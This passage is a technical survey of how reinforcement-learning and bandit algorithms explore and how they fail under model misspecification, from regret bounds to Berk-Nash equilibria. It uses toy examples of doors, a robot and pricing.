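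The leading term of TUCRL's regret grows with $\sqrt T$ and depends only on the reachable states. The unreachable states lengthen the initial period, for which the bound allows a loss proportional to the cube of the number of listed states. In simulations with the taxi, UCRL's regret grew linearly with time, while TUCRL learned to do well. The two performed similarly once the researchers removed the unreachable states. Fruit and colleagues shrank the confidence intervals to a hundredth of their theoretical width for this test, so the results show how the methods compare in practice, not how tight the guarantee is.

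TUCRL never stops reopening the routes to unvisited states, at longer and longer intervals, and its regret jumps each time. Fruit and colleagues prove that a learner can't avoid this kind of regret without risking far more. Suppose a robot limits itself to about $\log T$ pushes of the gate in $T$ steps. If the gate opens once in a thousand pushes, the robot needs about a thousand pushes to discover that it opens, and $\log T$ reaches a thousand only after $e^{1000}$ steps. With $\sqrt T$ pushes, the robot reaches a thousand after a million steps, but if the gate is welded shut, all $\sqrt T$ pushes are useless.

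*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) later improved the guarantee for weakly communicating MDPs. Its bound replaces the diameter with the span, which is the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states under the best policy. The span can be small even if the diameter is infinite. The algorithm restricts its planning to spans of at most $T^{1/5}$, which limits how far it pursues a distant reward. A gate that opens once in a thousand pushes gives a span of about 1,000, so the guarantee covers it only for runs of at least $10^{15}$ steps.

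### Exploring for any later reward

If the model will serve several purposes, the learner can explore without aiming at a particular reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the first, the learner acts and records which states follow which actions, without seeing any rewards. In the second, it receives a reward function, which may be chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must compute a good policy from its records without collecting more data.

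Their method has four steps.

1. For each state and each step of the episode, the learner invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward for a fixed number of episodes and keeps the policies the algorithm used.
2. It picks policies at random from this collection and follows them to gather data, trying all actions once it has reached the target state.
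3. It estimates the transition probabilities from the counts.
4. When it receives a reward function, it plans with the estimated model.

The first step gives the learner a reason to visit places it would not visit for ordinary reward. The robot would drive into the mud on purpose. It would also try to reach the lane behind the welded gate, but move on after the fixed number of episodes.

With enough data, the estimated model predicts the value of every policy, good or bad, to within $\varepsilon$ under every reward function, with a failure probability that the designer chooses. Later reward functions therefore require no new data. A policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the model is within $3\varepsilon$ of the best in the real environment, because planning, estimating the chosen policy's value, and estimating the best policy's value each add an error of at most $\varepsilon$.

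The method neglects states that no policy reaches with a probability of at least $\varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, where $S$ is the number of states and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, and reaching one affects the total reward by at most $H$, so together the neglected states change the value by at most $\varepsilon/2$. With 500 states, 100 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the cutoff is one in ten million. This bound requires rewards between 0 and 1, so if an accident is so bad that even a chance of one in ten million matters, the designer has to fit it into that range and set a much smaller $\varepsilon$.

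Exploring for every reward takes more episodes than exploring for one. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, by Ridel and Cohen (2026), compares the numbers needed when transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The results below are for small $\varepsilon$ and leave out constants and logarithms.

| What the data must support | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward function | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
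| A limited collection of reward functions, fixed in advance | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any reward function | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |

For a world with 500 states, the last row is 500 times the first. The extra factor arises because the learner has to prepare for any reward function it may be given later. For a single reward function, it needs to know only certain averages over the next states. For any reward function, it needs the whole distribution, because the reward could depend on any part of it.

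Jin and colleagues proved that the factor of $S$ is unavoidable, but their method needed $H^5$ where the table has $H^3$. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) dropped the invented rewards and sent the learner directly to where its value estimates were most uncertain. Another algorithm, as *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recounts, used exploration bonuses proportional to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. Ridel and Cohen proved that this algorithm's $H^3$ is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors. Their own method explores broadly and then plans pessimistically, penalizing actions that have little data.

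The second row of the table is probably more useful in practice. A designer who can list a model's purposes in advance needs about as much data as for a single purpose. Extra structure can also help. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports that the additional data requirement disappears in linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in features that the learner knows.

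All these guarantees still depend on a correct model class. Ridel and Cohen's learner starts with the full list of states and actions. If that list has one state for the mud, but the mud has a shallow end and a deep end, the robot's counts give an average chance of getting out. More visits make that average more precise but don't reveal that the two ends differ. For linear MDPs, Steier warns that using the guarantees with arbitrary features from a deep neural network violates realizability and can produce misleading confidence.

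## What happens to an error the confidence set excludes?

Suppose the three-door learner starts with only two models, (0,0) and (9,0), while the true rewards are still (0,8). Both models put door 3's reward at 0, so they undervalue the door, and the confidence set excludes its true reward of 8.

| Episode | Models left at the start | Choice | Predicted | Received | Underestimate | Disappointment | Regret |
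|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0), (9,0) | Door 2 | 9 | 0 | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 and later | (0,0) | Door 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The learner rejects (9,0) after one episode and then opens door 1 forever, losing 3 each time. Its total regret after 1,000 episodes is 3,005, compared with 8 when it had all four models.

From the second episode on, every prediction comes true. The learner still acts on the most favourable model it has, but that model underestimates the optimal value. The underestimate, $V^*-\tilde V=8-5=3$, accounts for the whole loss. The learner can't measure it, and more data doesn't help because all of it is about door 1.

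### Which excluded errors come to light?

An excluded under-valuing error doesn't always stay hidden. Suppose the two models are (0,6) and (9,6) instead. The learner opens door 2, gets nothing, and then opens door 3 because 6 is more than 5. It receives 8, which contradicts its last remaining model, but it has found the best door. The error stays hidden only if it lowers the option's most favourable prediction below what the learner expects to earn elsewhere. The locked gate in the robot's models is an error of this kind, so the robot keeps to the shortcut and never finds the dry lane behind the gate.

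When an error makes an option look better than it is, an optimistic agent keeps choosing that option and gets worse results than it predicted. Whether those results correct the error depends on the model class. Suppose the robot's class allows any chance of digging free, the true chance is 1/2, and the first five digs all succeed. A designer who trusts small samples too much might then set the confidence interval at 0.8 to 1, which excludes the true value. The shortcut looks better than it is, so the robot keeps taking it, landing in the mud and digging. As it digs more, its estimate falls towards 1/2 and the error disappears.

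A learner with a rigid class, in which no model has the right answer, can't recover like this. If the three-door learner starts with (9,0) and (9,8), a single visit to door 2 deletes both models and leaves the set empty. In a noisy world the set may never become empty. Sunehag and Hutter's test, for example, compares each model with the best-fitting one, so the best-fitting model always passes, however badly it fits. The robot whose models all fix the chance of digging free at one in two is in this position, and it keeps taking the shortcut although the road would earn more.

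The best fit in a rigid class can even turn a visible error into a silent one. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) shows how, using two options, A and B, and a class with one unknown number $\theta$. Every model in the class predicts $3\theta$ for A and $\theta$ for B. This is a small linear bandit, a problem in which the learner knows each option's features (here 3 and 1) and learns how much weight to give them.

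Suppose A really gives a reward of 2 and B gives 3, without noise. A learner that tries B first sets $\theta$ to 3 and predicts 9 for A. It then tries A and receives 2. After one trial of each, the least-squares fit is $\theta=0.9$, which predicts 2.7 for A and 0.9 for B. After ten trials of A, the predictions are about 2.1 and 0.7. The prediction for A keeps improving, while the prediction for B, which was exactly right at first, gets worse. Every positive $\theta$ favours A, so the learner never returns to B and receives 1 less per round than B would give. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) recounts a similar finding that an algorithm with optimal regret on exactly linear problems has regret that grows in proportion to time on some misspecified ones.

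*Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes* (Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, 2013) makes the general point for robots that, if the model class is misspecified, the model with the smallest prediction error may not lead to the best policy, even with unlimited data and computation. The paper proposes choosing the model whose policy earns the most reward. In the example above, that could be $\theta=-1$, which predicts −3 for A and −1 for B. Both predictions are far off, but the model ranks B first. Given unlimited data and computation, the paper's algorithm finds the best-performing model in the class. In experiments on two benchmark problems and a physical cart-pole system in water, it often did better than the usual method. The learner still needs data showing that B gives more reward.

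### Intervals that are too narrow

The robot's error is an example of hard exclusion, because no model in its class has the gate open and no amount of data can add one. In statistical exclusion, the class contains the true model, but the learner's confidence intervals are too narrow to include it. Statistical exclusion usually ends, because algorithms such as UCB1 eventually retry options they have abandoned, but this can take a very long time.

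Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, worked out how often this goes badly wrong. Their main example is KL-UCB, an optimistic bandit algorithm that fits its radius to an assumed family of reward distributions. If the designer assumes Gaussian (bell-shaped) rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, the score of an option after $n$ trials is

$$\text{average so far}+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}}$$

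at round $t$. If the assumption is right, expected regret grows as slowly as it can for any algorithm that does well across the whole family. An option with a gap of $\Delta$ to the best one gets about $2\sigma^2\log T/\Delta^2$ trials in $T$ rounds.

Now suppose the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. For two options, Fan and Glynn proved that the number $N$ of plays of the worse one satisfies

$$P(N>x)\approx x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$$

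for $x$ from somewhat above $\log T$ to almost $T$. The approximation concerns the exponent for large $T$, and leaves out constants and other slowly changing factors.

| True variance ÷ assumed variance | Chance of more than $x$ wasted plays | Expected wasted plays grow at least about as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x^{-1}$ | $\log T$ |
| 1.5 | $x^{-2/3}$ | $T^{1/3}$ |
| 2 | $x^{-1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| 4 | $x^{-1/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

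If the true variance is twice the assumed variance, the chance of wasting half of all rounds is roughly $1/\sqrt T$. Those runs alone contribute about $T/2\times1/\sqrt T=\sqrt T/2$ wasted plays to the average. After a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $\log T$ is about 14. Most runs still go well, but a few disastrous ones raise the average.

The first row shows that very bad runs occur even if the variance is right. Their probability depends on the family of distributions. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, Fan and Glynn found that it declines somewhat faster than $1/x$. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends upper limits on the probability of large regret to much broader families, such as all distributions on a bounded interval, and shows that these families lack the property from which Fan and Glynn derived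 the $1/x$ decline.

### A few bad rewards at the start

The error comes from early bad luck on the best option. Suppose option A pays 0.1 on average, option B pays 0, and the designer assumes a variance of 1. If A's first four rewards average −2, A's score rises above 0 only when $\log t$ passes 8, at about round 3,000. If they average −3, it takes until about round 66 million. The actual wait is a little longer, because A's score must exceed B's, which is slightly above 0. The chance that A's first four rewards average −2 or less is about 1 in 75,000 if the variance is 1 as assumed, but about 1 in 670 if it is actually 2.

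The same reasoning gives the exponent. For the learner to neglect the best option until round $T$, that option's average after $n$ trials has to be about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log T/n}$ below the other option's mean. If the two means are close, the chance of this is roughly

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{n}{2\sigma_0^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma^2\log T}{n}\Big)=T^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}.$$

The assumed variance determines how far the average has to fall, and the true variance determines how likely it is to fall that far. The number of trials cancels out, so a few very bad rewards can be enough. A wider gap between the means makes such a fall less likely, but for small $n$ it doesn't change the exponent.

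The learner can overrate the worse option for $T$ rounds only if it gets unusually high rewards on roughly $T$ plays, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with $T$. Fan and Glynn also proved that in runs where the learner plays an inferior option very often, its average for that option is almost certainly close to the true mean. Large regret therefore comes from underrating the best option. The three-door example has the same asymmetry, but here the class contains the true model.

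Fan and Glynn simulated two options with means of 0.1 and 0. The algorithm assumed a variance of 1, while the true variance ranged from 1 to 4. They measured how often the algorithm spent at least 80% of its rounds on the worse option. The exponents approached the predicted values, from −1 for a true variance of 1 to −1/4 for a true variance of 4.

Intervals can also be too narrow if the designer has the variance right but wrongly treats the rewards as independent. If a shortcut stays muddy for days after rain, the robot has long runs of bad trips, and ten trips in one wet week give it less information than ten spread over a year. Fan and Glynn give an example where the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the best option succeeds 80% of the time and the second-best 70%. If the rewards are independent, the exponent is −1.34. If the best option instead succeeds with probability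 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure, it still succeeds 80% of the time overall, but the exponent is −0.58, and expected wasted plays grow at least about as fast as $T^{0.42}$.

### More exploration and its price

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more than the assumed family requires. For Gaussian rewards, this means multiplying the assumed variance $\sigma^2$ by $1+b$, which widens the radius by a factor of $\sqrt{1+b}$. If $\sigma^2$ was correct, the chance of more than $x$ wasted plays then falls as $x^{-(1+b)}$. If it was too low, expected regret remains logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most $(1+b)\sigma^2$. In simulations of 7,000 rounds with $b$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the exponents were close to −1, −1.25, −1.5 and −1.75.

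With the remedy, the learner plays each inferior option about $1+b$ times as often. With a variance of 1, a gap of 1/2 and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 74 plays without the remedy and 147 with $b=1$. The extra plays reduce total reward by about 37, which seems a small loss for the protection. Fan and Glynn proved that no algorithm can get the lighter tail throughout the family while losing less reward.

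To choose $b$, the designer needs an upper limit on the variance. For rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is 1/4. UCB1 has the radius of Gaussian KL-UCB with an assumed variance of 1, four times this limit, so it has a large margin when rewards are independent. For unbounded rewards, the designer has to get the limit from outside knowledge or from data. The learner's own data are least useful for the option it has abandoned, since it has only a few rewards from that option. Dependence between rewards is harder to allow for. Fan and Glynn prove guarantees for certain Markov chains, but for more general processes they have only simulations in which the remedy also works.

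None of this helps with hard exclusion, because widening an interval within the class doesn't add a model with an open gate.

### Widening the set beyond the class

A designer who suspects that every model in the class is somewhat wrong can add a margin $\varepsilon$ to every prediction. The usual condition is that some model in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every option. In the three-door example with (0,0) and (9,0), this holds only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 8, because both models are wrong by 8 about door 3. But any margin above 5 would make the learner open that door, because the most favourable prediction for it would then exceed the known reward of door 1.

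The drawback is that the margin doesn't shrink as the learner collects data. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, studied linear bandits with $k$ options, $d$ features and $n$ rounds. They proved that a method that gradually eliminates options has an expected regret of at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{dn\log(nk)}+\varepsilon n\sqrt d\,\log n.$$

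The second term grows in proportion to time or slightly faster. If the designer knows $\varepsilon$ and builds it into the elimination rule, the factor $\log n$ disappears, but a loss proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round remains. With ten features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this loss is about 0.03 per round times a constant. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same method when the available options change between rounds according to a Markov chain. Knowing $\varepsilon$ again removes only a logarithmic factor.

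Lattimore and colleagues show that LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits, can fail under misspecification in contextual bandits, where the best option depends on the situation. They describe a larger exploration bonus that corrects this failure, but the designer has to know $\varepsilon$ to compute it. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, enlarge the confidence bounds of an algorithm that learns smooth functions, and their method also needs $\varepsilon$ as an input. They show that in general no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to $\varepsilon T$ over $T$ rounds.

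The learner can't always find out $\varepsilon$ from its data. Lattimore and colleagues, building on earlier work by Du and others, construct problems in which one option gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. The features are arranged so that, for every option, some linear model predicts 1 for that option and between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for all the others. With 400 features and $\varepsilon=0.5$, there can be about 268,000 options, and any learner that is sure to find the good one needs about 134,000 trials on average in the worst case. Until the learner tries the good option, every reward is 0, which a model with all weights at zero fits perfectly, so nothing in the data suggests that $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 rather than 0.

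The same researchers have an encouraging result for small errors. With ten features, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and no noise, a learner can find an option within 0.11 of the best by testing about 50 well-chosen ones, however many options there are. But someone has to know that the 0.01 limit on the error also holds for untried options. An engineer might be able to derive such a limit from physical tolerances.

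A single $\varepsilon$ for all options is demanding in an MDP, where a model may be badly wrong about a few situations that rarely occur. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) replaces $\varepsilon$ with an average error $\zeta$ over the states and actions that a policy visits. The learner keeps every model within a certain distance of the best fit, with one part of the distance allowing for noise in the data and another for the bias of the class. This set is meant to contain the best approximation in the class, since it may never contain the truth. After $K$ episodes, the regret is of order $\sqrt K+K\zeta$, times factors for the complexity of the class and the length of an episode.

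Under this weaker condition, the learner's predictions may be too low in some states, but Li and Yang prove that they are nearly high enough on average along the path of the best policy. The locked gate is on that path, so $\zeta$ is large for the robot and the guarantee is weak. One version of their method doesn't require $\zeta$ as an input, but its regret still contains the term $K\zeta$, so a designer still has to estimate $\zeta$ to predict how well the method will do.

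### Errors that shrink near the best option

A model can be very wrong about bad options without misleading a learner, provided it doesn't make them look like the best one. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, turned this into a condition. Let $f_0(x)$ be the true reward of option $x$, $f^*$ the true reward of the best option, and $f$ some model in the class. They require that

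$$|f(x)-f_0(x)|\le\rho\,\big(f^*-f_0(x)\big)$$

for every option, with $\rho$ below 1. If the best option pays 10 and another pays 4, then with $\rho=0.5$ the model may put the second one anywhere between 1 and 7. At the best option the right-hand side is zero, so the model has to be exactly right there.

This rules out the silent kind of loss. Some model in the class gives the best option its true value, so an optimistic learner that keeps this model in its set never underestimates what it could earn. Errors about other options add little. Let $r=f^*-f_0(x)$ be the real regret of choosing $x$, and let $g=f^*-f(x)$ be the regret according to the model. Then

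$$r=g+f(x)-f_0(x)\le g+\rho r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\le\frac{g}{1-\rho}.$$

The usual argument for optimism bounds $g$, and the misspecification only multiplies that bound by $1/(1-\rho)$, which doubles it when $\rho=0.5$. The theorem requires a much smaller $\rho$ because the learner also has to keep the good model in its set despite the biased data.

For LinUCB, $\rho$ has to be below roughly $1/(8d\sqrt{\log T})$. With ten features and a trillion rounds, that limit is about 0.0024, so the error at each option may be at most about a quarter of one percent of its gap. Liu, Yin and Wang point out that $1/\sqrt{\log T}$ is still about 0.19 after a trillion rounds and conclude that LinUCB tolerates a constant level of misspecification in most practical cases, but the 0.19 leaves out the factor $8d$.

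*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on $T$ with a method that samples options in batches and eliminates the clearly inferior ones. The method still requires $\rho$ to be at most on the order of $1/\sqrt d$. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) gives an explicit version of this limit, $\rho\le1/(64\sqrt d)$, or about 0.005 for ten features. The true limits may be far less strict. The 2023 paper conjectures that some algorithm can handle any $\rho$ below 1.

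The condition on error size that Krishnamurthy uses also depends on the gaps. Checking either condition requires knowing the best option's true reward and how far every other option falls short of it, and someone who knew that could simply choose the best option. A designer may have good reasons to think that a model is accurate around a well-tested design, but this doesn't establish either condition, because both concern the best option overall, which may be untested.

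A weaker version of the condition allows the model to be wrong by the same constant everywhere. In a linear model, the designer can account for this error by adding a constant feature, whose weight the learner estimates along with the others. This feature doesn't help with the locked gate, where the model is wrong about one particular option.

### Wrong values, right choice

Banerjee and Gopalan show that standard algorithms sometimes find the best policy even though the model is far from the truth. In their class, which predicts $3\theta$ for A and $\theta$ for B, if A really pays 20 and B pays 18, the closest model is wrong by 8.5 about both options, although their payoffs differ by only 2. But the least-squares estimate of $\theta$ always lies between $20/3$, which fits A exactly, and 18, which fits B exactly. Every value in this range makes A look better, so the learner chooses A whatever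 mixture of data it has.

As the learner keeps choosing A, its $\theta$ approaches 6.7. It then predicts a reward of 6.7 for B, whose actual reward is 18. This error doesn't reduce the reward the learner earns, but anyone who used the model to estimate B's reward would greatly underestimate it.

For this class, the good case is any problem where both rewards are positive and A's is higher, or both are negative and B's is higher. In the example with rewards of 2 for A and 3 for B, the learner went wrong because both rewards were positive but B's was higher.

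The general condition for a linear bandit with $d$ features applies to every group of $d$ options whose feature vectors are linearly independent. The weights that exactly fit the true rewards of each group must rank the truly best option first among all the options. Any least-squares fit to noise-free data is a weighted average of these exact fits, so it also ranks the best option first.

With noise, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt T$ for both LinUCB and a greedy learner that picks a random option with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at round $t$. For LinUCB, rewards slightly different from the true ones must also satisfy the condition. The guarantee for the greedy learner depends on the gaps, not on the size of the misspecification.

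Checking the condition directly requires the true reward of every option, and with 100 options and ten features there are about 17 trillion groups of ten to check. A designer with a trusted simulator could test it on a small problem, or look for plausible reward patterns that violate it. The learner can't check it from its own data if it has stopped trying some options.

Banerjee and Gopalan have a similar result for fitted Q-learning in MDPs, which estimates the value of each action by working backwards from the end of an episode. Their condition is that, at every step, the fit ranks the best action first in every state whenever the fits for later steps do so. The data come from a fixed behaviour policy, so the learner doesn't choose where to explore. If the condition holds with some margin, the method finds the best policy with high probability after enough episodes, even if its value estimates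 are very inaccurate. Whether it holds depends on the true rewards and transitions, and on how often the behaviour policy visits each part of the environment.

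## Can the learner notice that the truth lies outside its set?

A learner can notice an error only if the error affects its data. The three-door learner that starts with (0,0) and (9,0) gets a 0 from door 2 and then 5s from door 1 forever. Door 3 gives 8, but the learner would see the same data if door 3 gave 0. So any test that reports an error when door 3 gives 8 would also report one when door 3 gives 0, even though the learner's last remaining model would then be correct.

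The same argument works for any learner. Suppose two worlds, $M$ and $M'$, differ only in what happens after one particular action in one particular state. Let $h$ be a record of $n$ steps, and $h_t$ the part of it that the learner has seen when it picks its action at step $t$. In world $M$, the probability of the record is

$$P_M(h)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t|h_t)\,M(r_t,s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's rule for picking actions and $M(\cdot)$ is the chance of each reward and next state. The rule depends only on the record, so it is the same in both worlds. If the critical action doesn't occur in $h$, all the other factors are the same too, and $P_M(h)=P_{M'}(h)$.

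A test is a rule that uses the record to decide whether to raise an alarm. If the learner never takes the critical action, every test raises an alarm equally often in both worlds. If $v$ is the probability that the learner takes it at least once, the two alarm rates can differ by at most $v$. A learner that opens door 3 with probability 0.001 in each of 100 episodes has $v\approx0.095$, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the error at most 14.5% of the time.

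More data about the other doors doesn't change this limit, but outside knowledge can if it rules out one of the two worlds. For example, an engineer who knows that doors 1 and 3 open into the same room can infer the reward behind one from the other. But the learner can't check that knowledge without opening door 3.

### Three warning signs

The simplest sign that the truth lies outside the set is that the set becomes empty. If all the three-door learner's models wrongly put 9 behind door 2, opening that door eliminates them all. This test needs no statistics, but it works only if every model rules out something that happens, which is rare in a noisy world.

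The second sign is that the results keep fitting every model in the set poorly. The robot whose models all put the chance of digging free at one in two, when it is really one in ten, might get free twice in its first twenty digs. If its models were right, it would get free two or fewer times in only about one of every 5,000 sets of twenty digs.

To notice that the truth lies outside its set, the robot has to compare its models with the data, but Bayesian updating only compares models with each other. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) describes an agent that considers two possible states, A and B. Suppose that signal a appears 70% of the time in state A and 30% of the time in state B, and that the agent starts with even odds. After twenty a's in a row, the agent is almost certain of A and puts the chance of B at about one in 23 million. Yet such a run has a probability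 of only about one in 1,250 in state A and is even less likely in state B. The agent still expects 30% of future signals to be b.

A test that pools all the data can also fail to detect a misfit. In the example with predictions of $3\theta$ for A and $\theta$ for B, the learner tried B once and then stayed with A. After a thousand trials of A, the model fits almost perfectly, and the one reward from B looks like an outlier. The learner would have to test the fit for each option separately, but one reward from B is weak evidence when rewards are noisy.

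The third sign is that intervals fail more often than their stated error rate. Suppose the designer assumes that rewards have a variance of 1, but the true variance is 2. If rewards are normally distributed, 5% should lie more than 1.96 from the mean, but about 17% do. Even 12 in a hundred would be suspicious, because if the variance were 1, a hundred rewards would include 12 or more that far out only about once in 230 times. A learner stuck on the worse option can run this test on its thousands of rewards from that option, then widen its interval for the better option it abandoned. This helps only if both options are about equally noisy.

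Dependence between rewards is harder to see. In Fan and Glynn's example, the best option's successes come in streaks, but a model with independent rewards could still correctly predict its overall success rate of 80%. However, the model's 95% intervals for averages over many trials miss about 19% of the time.

| Warning sign | Excluded error it catches | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No model is left | Every model says door 2 gives 9, but it gives 0 | Some model allows every outcome, however improbable |
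| The models keep misfitting | Every model says half of all digs succeed, but one in ten does | The test pools situations in which the errors cancel out |
| Intervals miss too often | The designer assumes half the true variance | The abandoned option is noisier than the ones still in use |

All three depend on data about the thing the models get wrong. They are therefore best at catching over-valuing errors, which lead the learner to collect that data, and they can't catch an under-valuing error that produces none, such as the locked gate. An alarm also doesn't show which model to add.

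### A seller who stops learning

Economists have long studied how people who act sensibly on wrong beliefs can go on holding them. In 1974 Michael Rothschild analysed a monopolist who doesn't know the demand for a product. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that this is often like a two-armed bandit problem, in which each price is an option and the seller has to experiment to learn. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, recount Rothschild's result that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand. Because the seller discounts future profits, trying a price again after some bad luck with it can cost more than the information is worth.

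Economists call this incomplete learning. Harrison and colleagues give an example with two possible demand curves. At price $p$, a customer buys with probability $1.4-0.9p$ under the first and $0.8-0.3p$ under the second. Both curves give a probability of 1/2 at a price of 1, so the seller can't learn which curve is right from sales at that price.

Suppose the seller assigns probability 2/3 to the second curve and always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer, which is exactly 1. The seller's belief never changes, and revenue stays at 0.5 per customer. The best price would earn 0.544 per customer if the first curve is true and 0.533 if the second is.

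The seller considers both curves possible, so the truth lies inside its set, and optimism corrects the error. An optimistic seller charges about 0.78, the best price under the more favourable first curve. At that price 70% of customers buy if the first curve is true and 57% if the second is, so the seller soon learns which curve is true. Harrison and colleagues proved a similar result for two modified versions of the short-sighted policy. Under these versions, the total expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the curve, stays below a constant however many customers arrive.

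### Beliefs that their own consequences confirm

In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined self-confirming equilibrium for players in a game. Pierpaolo Battigalli had introduced the same idea in 1987 under another name, according to Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. An equilibrium of this kind satisfies two conditions:

1. Each player's action is the best one given what that player believes about the others.
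2. Given that action, the belief predicts exactly the feedback that the player receives.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, a player's beliefs can be wrong about anything that the player's own action doesn't reveal. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, beliefs about the other players have to be correct. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash equilibria.

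The three-door learner is a one-player case. Given the belief (0,0), door 1 is the best choice, and the belief correctly predicts its reward of 5. The learner is wrong only off the path of play, meaning about the rewards from doors it doesn't open. If it also saw what those doors would have given, the second condition would fail.

### Beliefs that are wrong about what the learner sees

A learner with a misspecified class can also settle on a belief that its own data contradict. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) extends the theory to cover this case. It keeps the first condition and replaces the second with the weaker requirement that the learner believe only in the models that fit its data best. The name refers to Robert Berk, who proved in 1966 that a Bayesian learner's belief concentrates on the best-fitting models even if none of them fits well. The theory assumes that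 some model allows every outcome that can happen, which excludes the case of an empty set.

Liang gives the example of a researcher who works hard on a paper after a good first reaction and not after a bad one. The true chance of acceptance is 2/3 after a good reaction and zero after a bad one. The researcher considers two models. The first puts these chances at 3/4 and zero, and the second at 2/3 and 1/10. The first model fits better, so the researcher believes it, and the same habits remain optimal. This belief is wrong about outcomes the researcher observes, but it would take about 400 papers with good first reactions to make the true rate a thousand times likelier than 3/4.

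Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the definition to problems in which actions change the state. They measure the misfit of a model $\theta$ by

$$K(m,\theta)=\sum_{s,a}m(s,a)\sum_{s'}Q(s'|s,a)\,\ln\frac{Q(s'|s,a)}{Q_\theta(s'|s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ gives the true transition probabilities, $Q_\theta$ gives the model's, and $m(s,a)$ is the long-run share of time the learner spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The misfit is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are correct wherever $m(s,a)$ is positive. Where $m(s,a)$ is zero, the model's probabilities don't affect the misfit.

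Their first example is a seller who chooses between a low and a high price. A sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely, but in every model in the seller's class, the chance of a sale depends only on that day's price. Suppose the low price is 1, the high price is 2, and the true chances of a sale are as follows.

| | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| After a sale | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| After no sale | 0.5 | 0.2 |

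A seller who always charges the low price makes a sale in 5/6 of periods and earns 0.83 per period. In the best-fitting models, the chance of a sale is 5/6 at the low price and can be anything at the high price. If the seller is certain that the high price never leads to a sale, always charging the low price is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

On the path of play, this seller expects sales at the same rate in every period, but the rate is 0.9 after a sale and 0.5 otherwise. The total number of sales matches the seller's prediction, so a test of the total finds nothing. A test that separates periods by whether the previous one had a sale would give strong evidence of the error within about a hundred periods. The seller is also wrong about the high price, but no test can detect that error because it is off the path of play.

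Experimenting corrects the second error, but not the first. If the seller occasionally tries the high price, it produces a sale about 53% of the time and earns 1.07 on average, so the seller switches. But high prices reduce later sales. Once the seller always charges the high price, sales fall to one period in three and earnings fall to 0.67, less than the seller earned before experimenting. Occasional trials of the low price now produce a sale 63% of the time and earn 0.63 on average, so the high price still looks better. The best long-run policy is to charge the high price only after a sale, which earns 0.89, but no model in the class can represent why this policy is best.

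### When the learner thinks it has nothing left to learn

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour settles down and the learner is impatient enough, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They don't claim that learning can lead to every such equilibrium. For a patient learner, the theorem also requires exhaustive learning, which means that the learner doesn't expect its belief to change whatever it does. If $B$ is Bayes' rule, the belief $\mu^*$ has to satisfy

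$$\mu^*=B(s,a,s',\mu^*)$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ and every next state $s'$ that the learner considers possible.

Exhaustive learning depends on what the learner expects to find out. A three-door learner with the models (9,0) and (9,8) that stays with door 2 doesn't satisfy the condition, because it knows that opening door 3 would show which model is right. A learner whose only model is (0,0) does satisfy it, because it is sure that door 3 is empty and expects to learn nothing by opening it. So exhaustive learning still allows an error to last when the learner's models exclude the truth.

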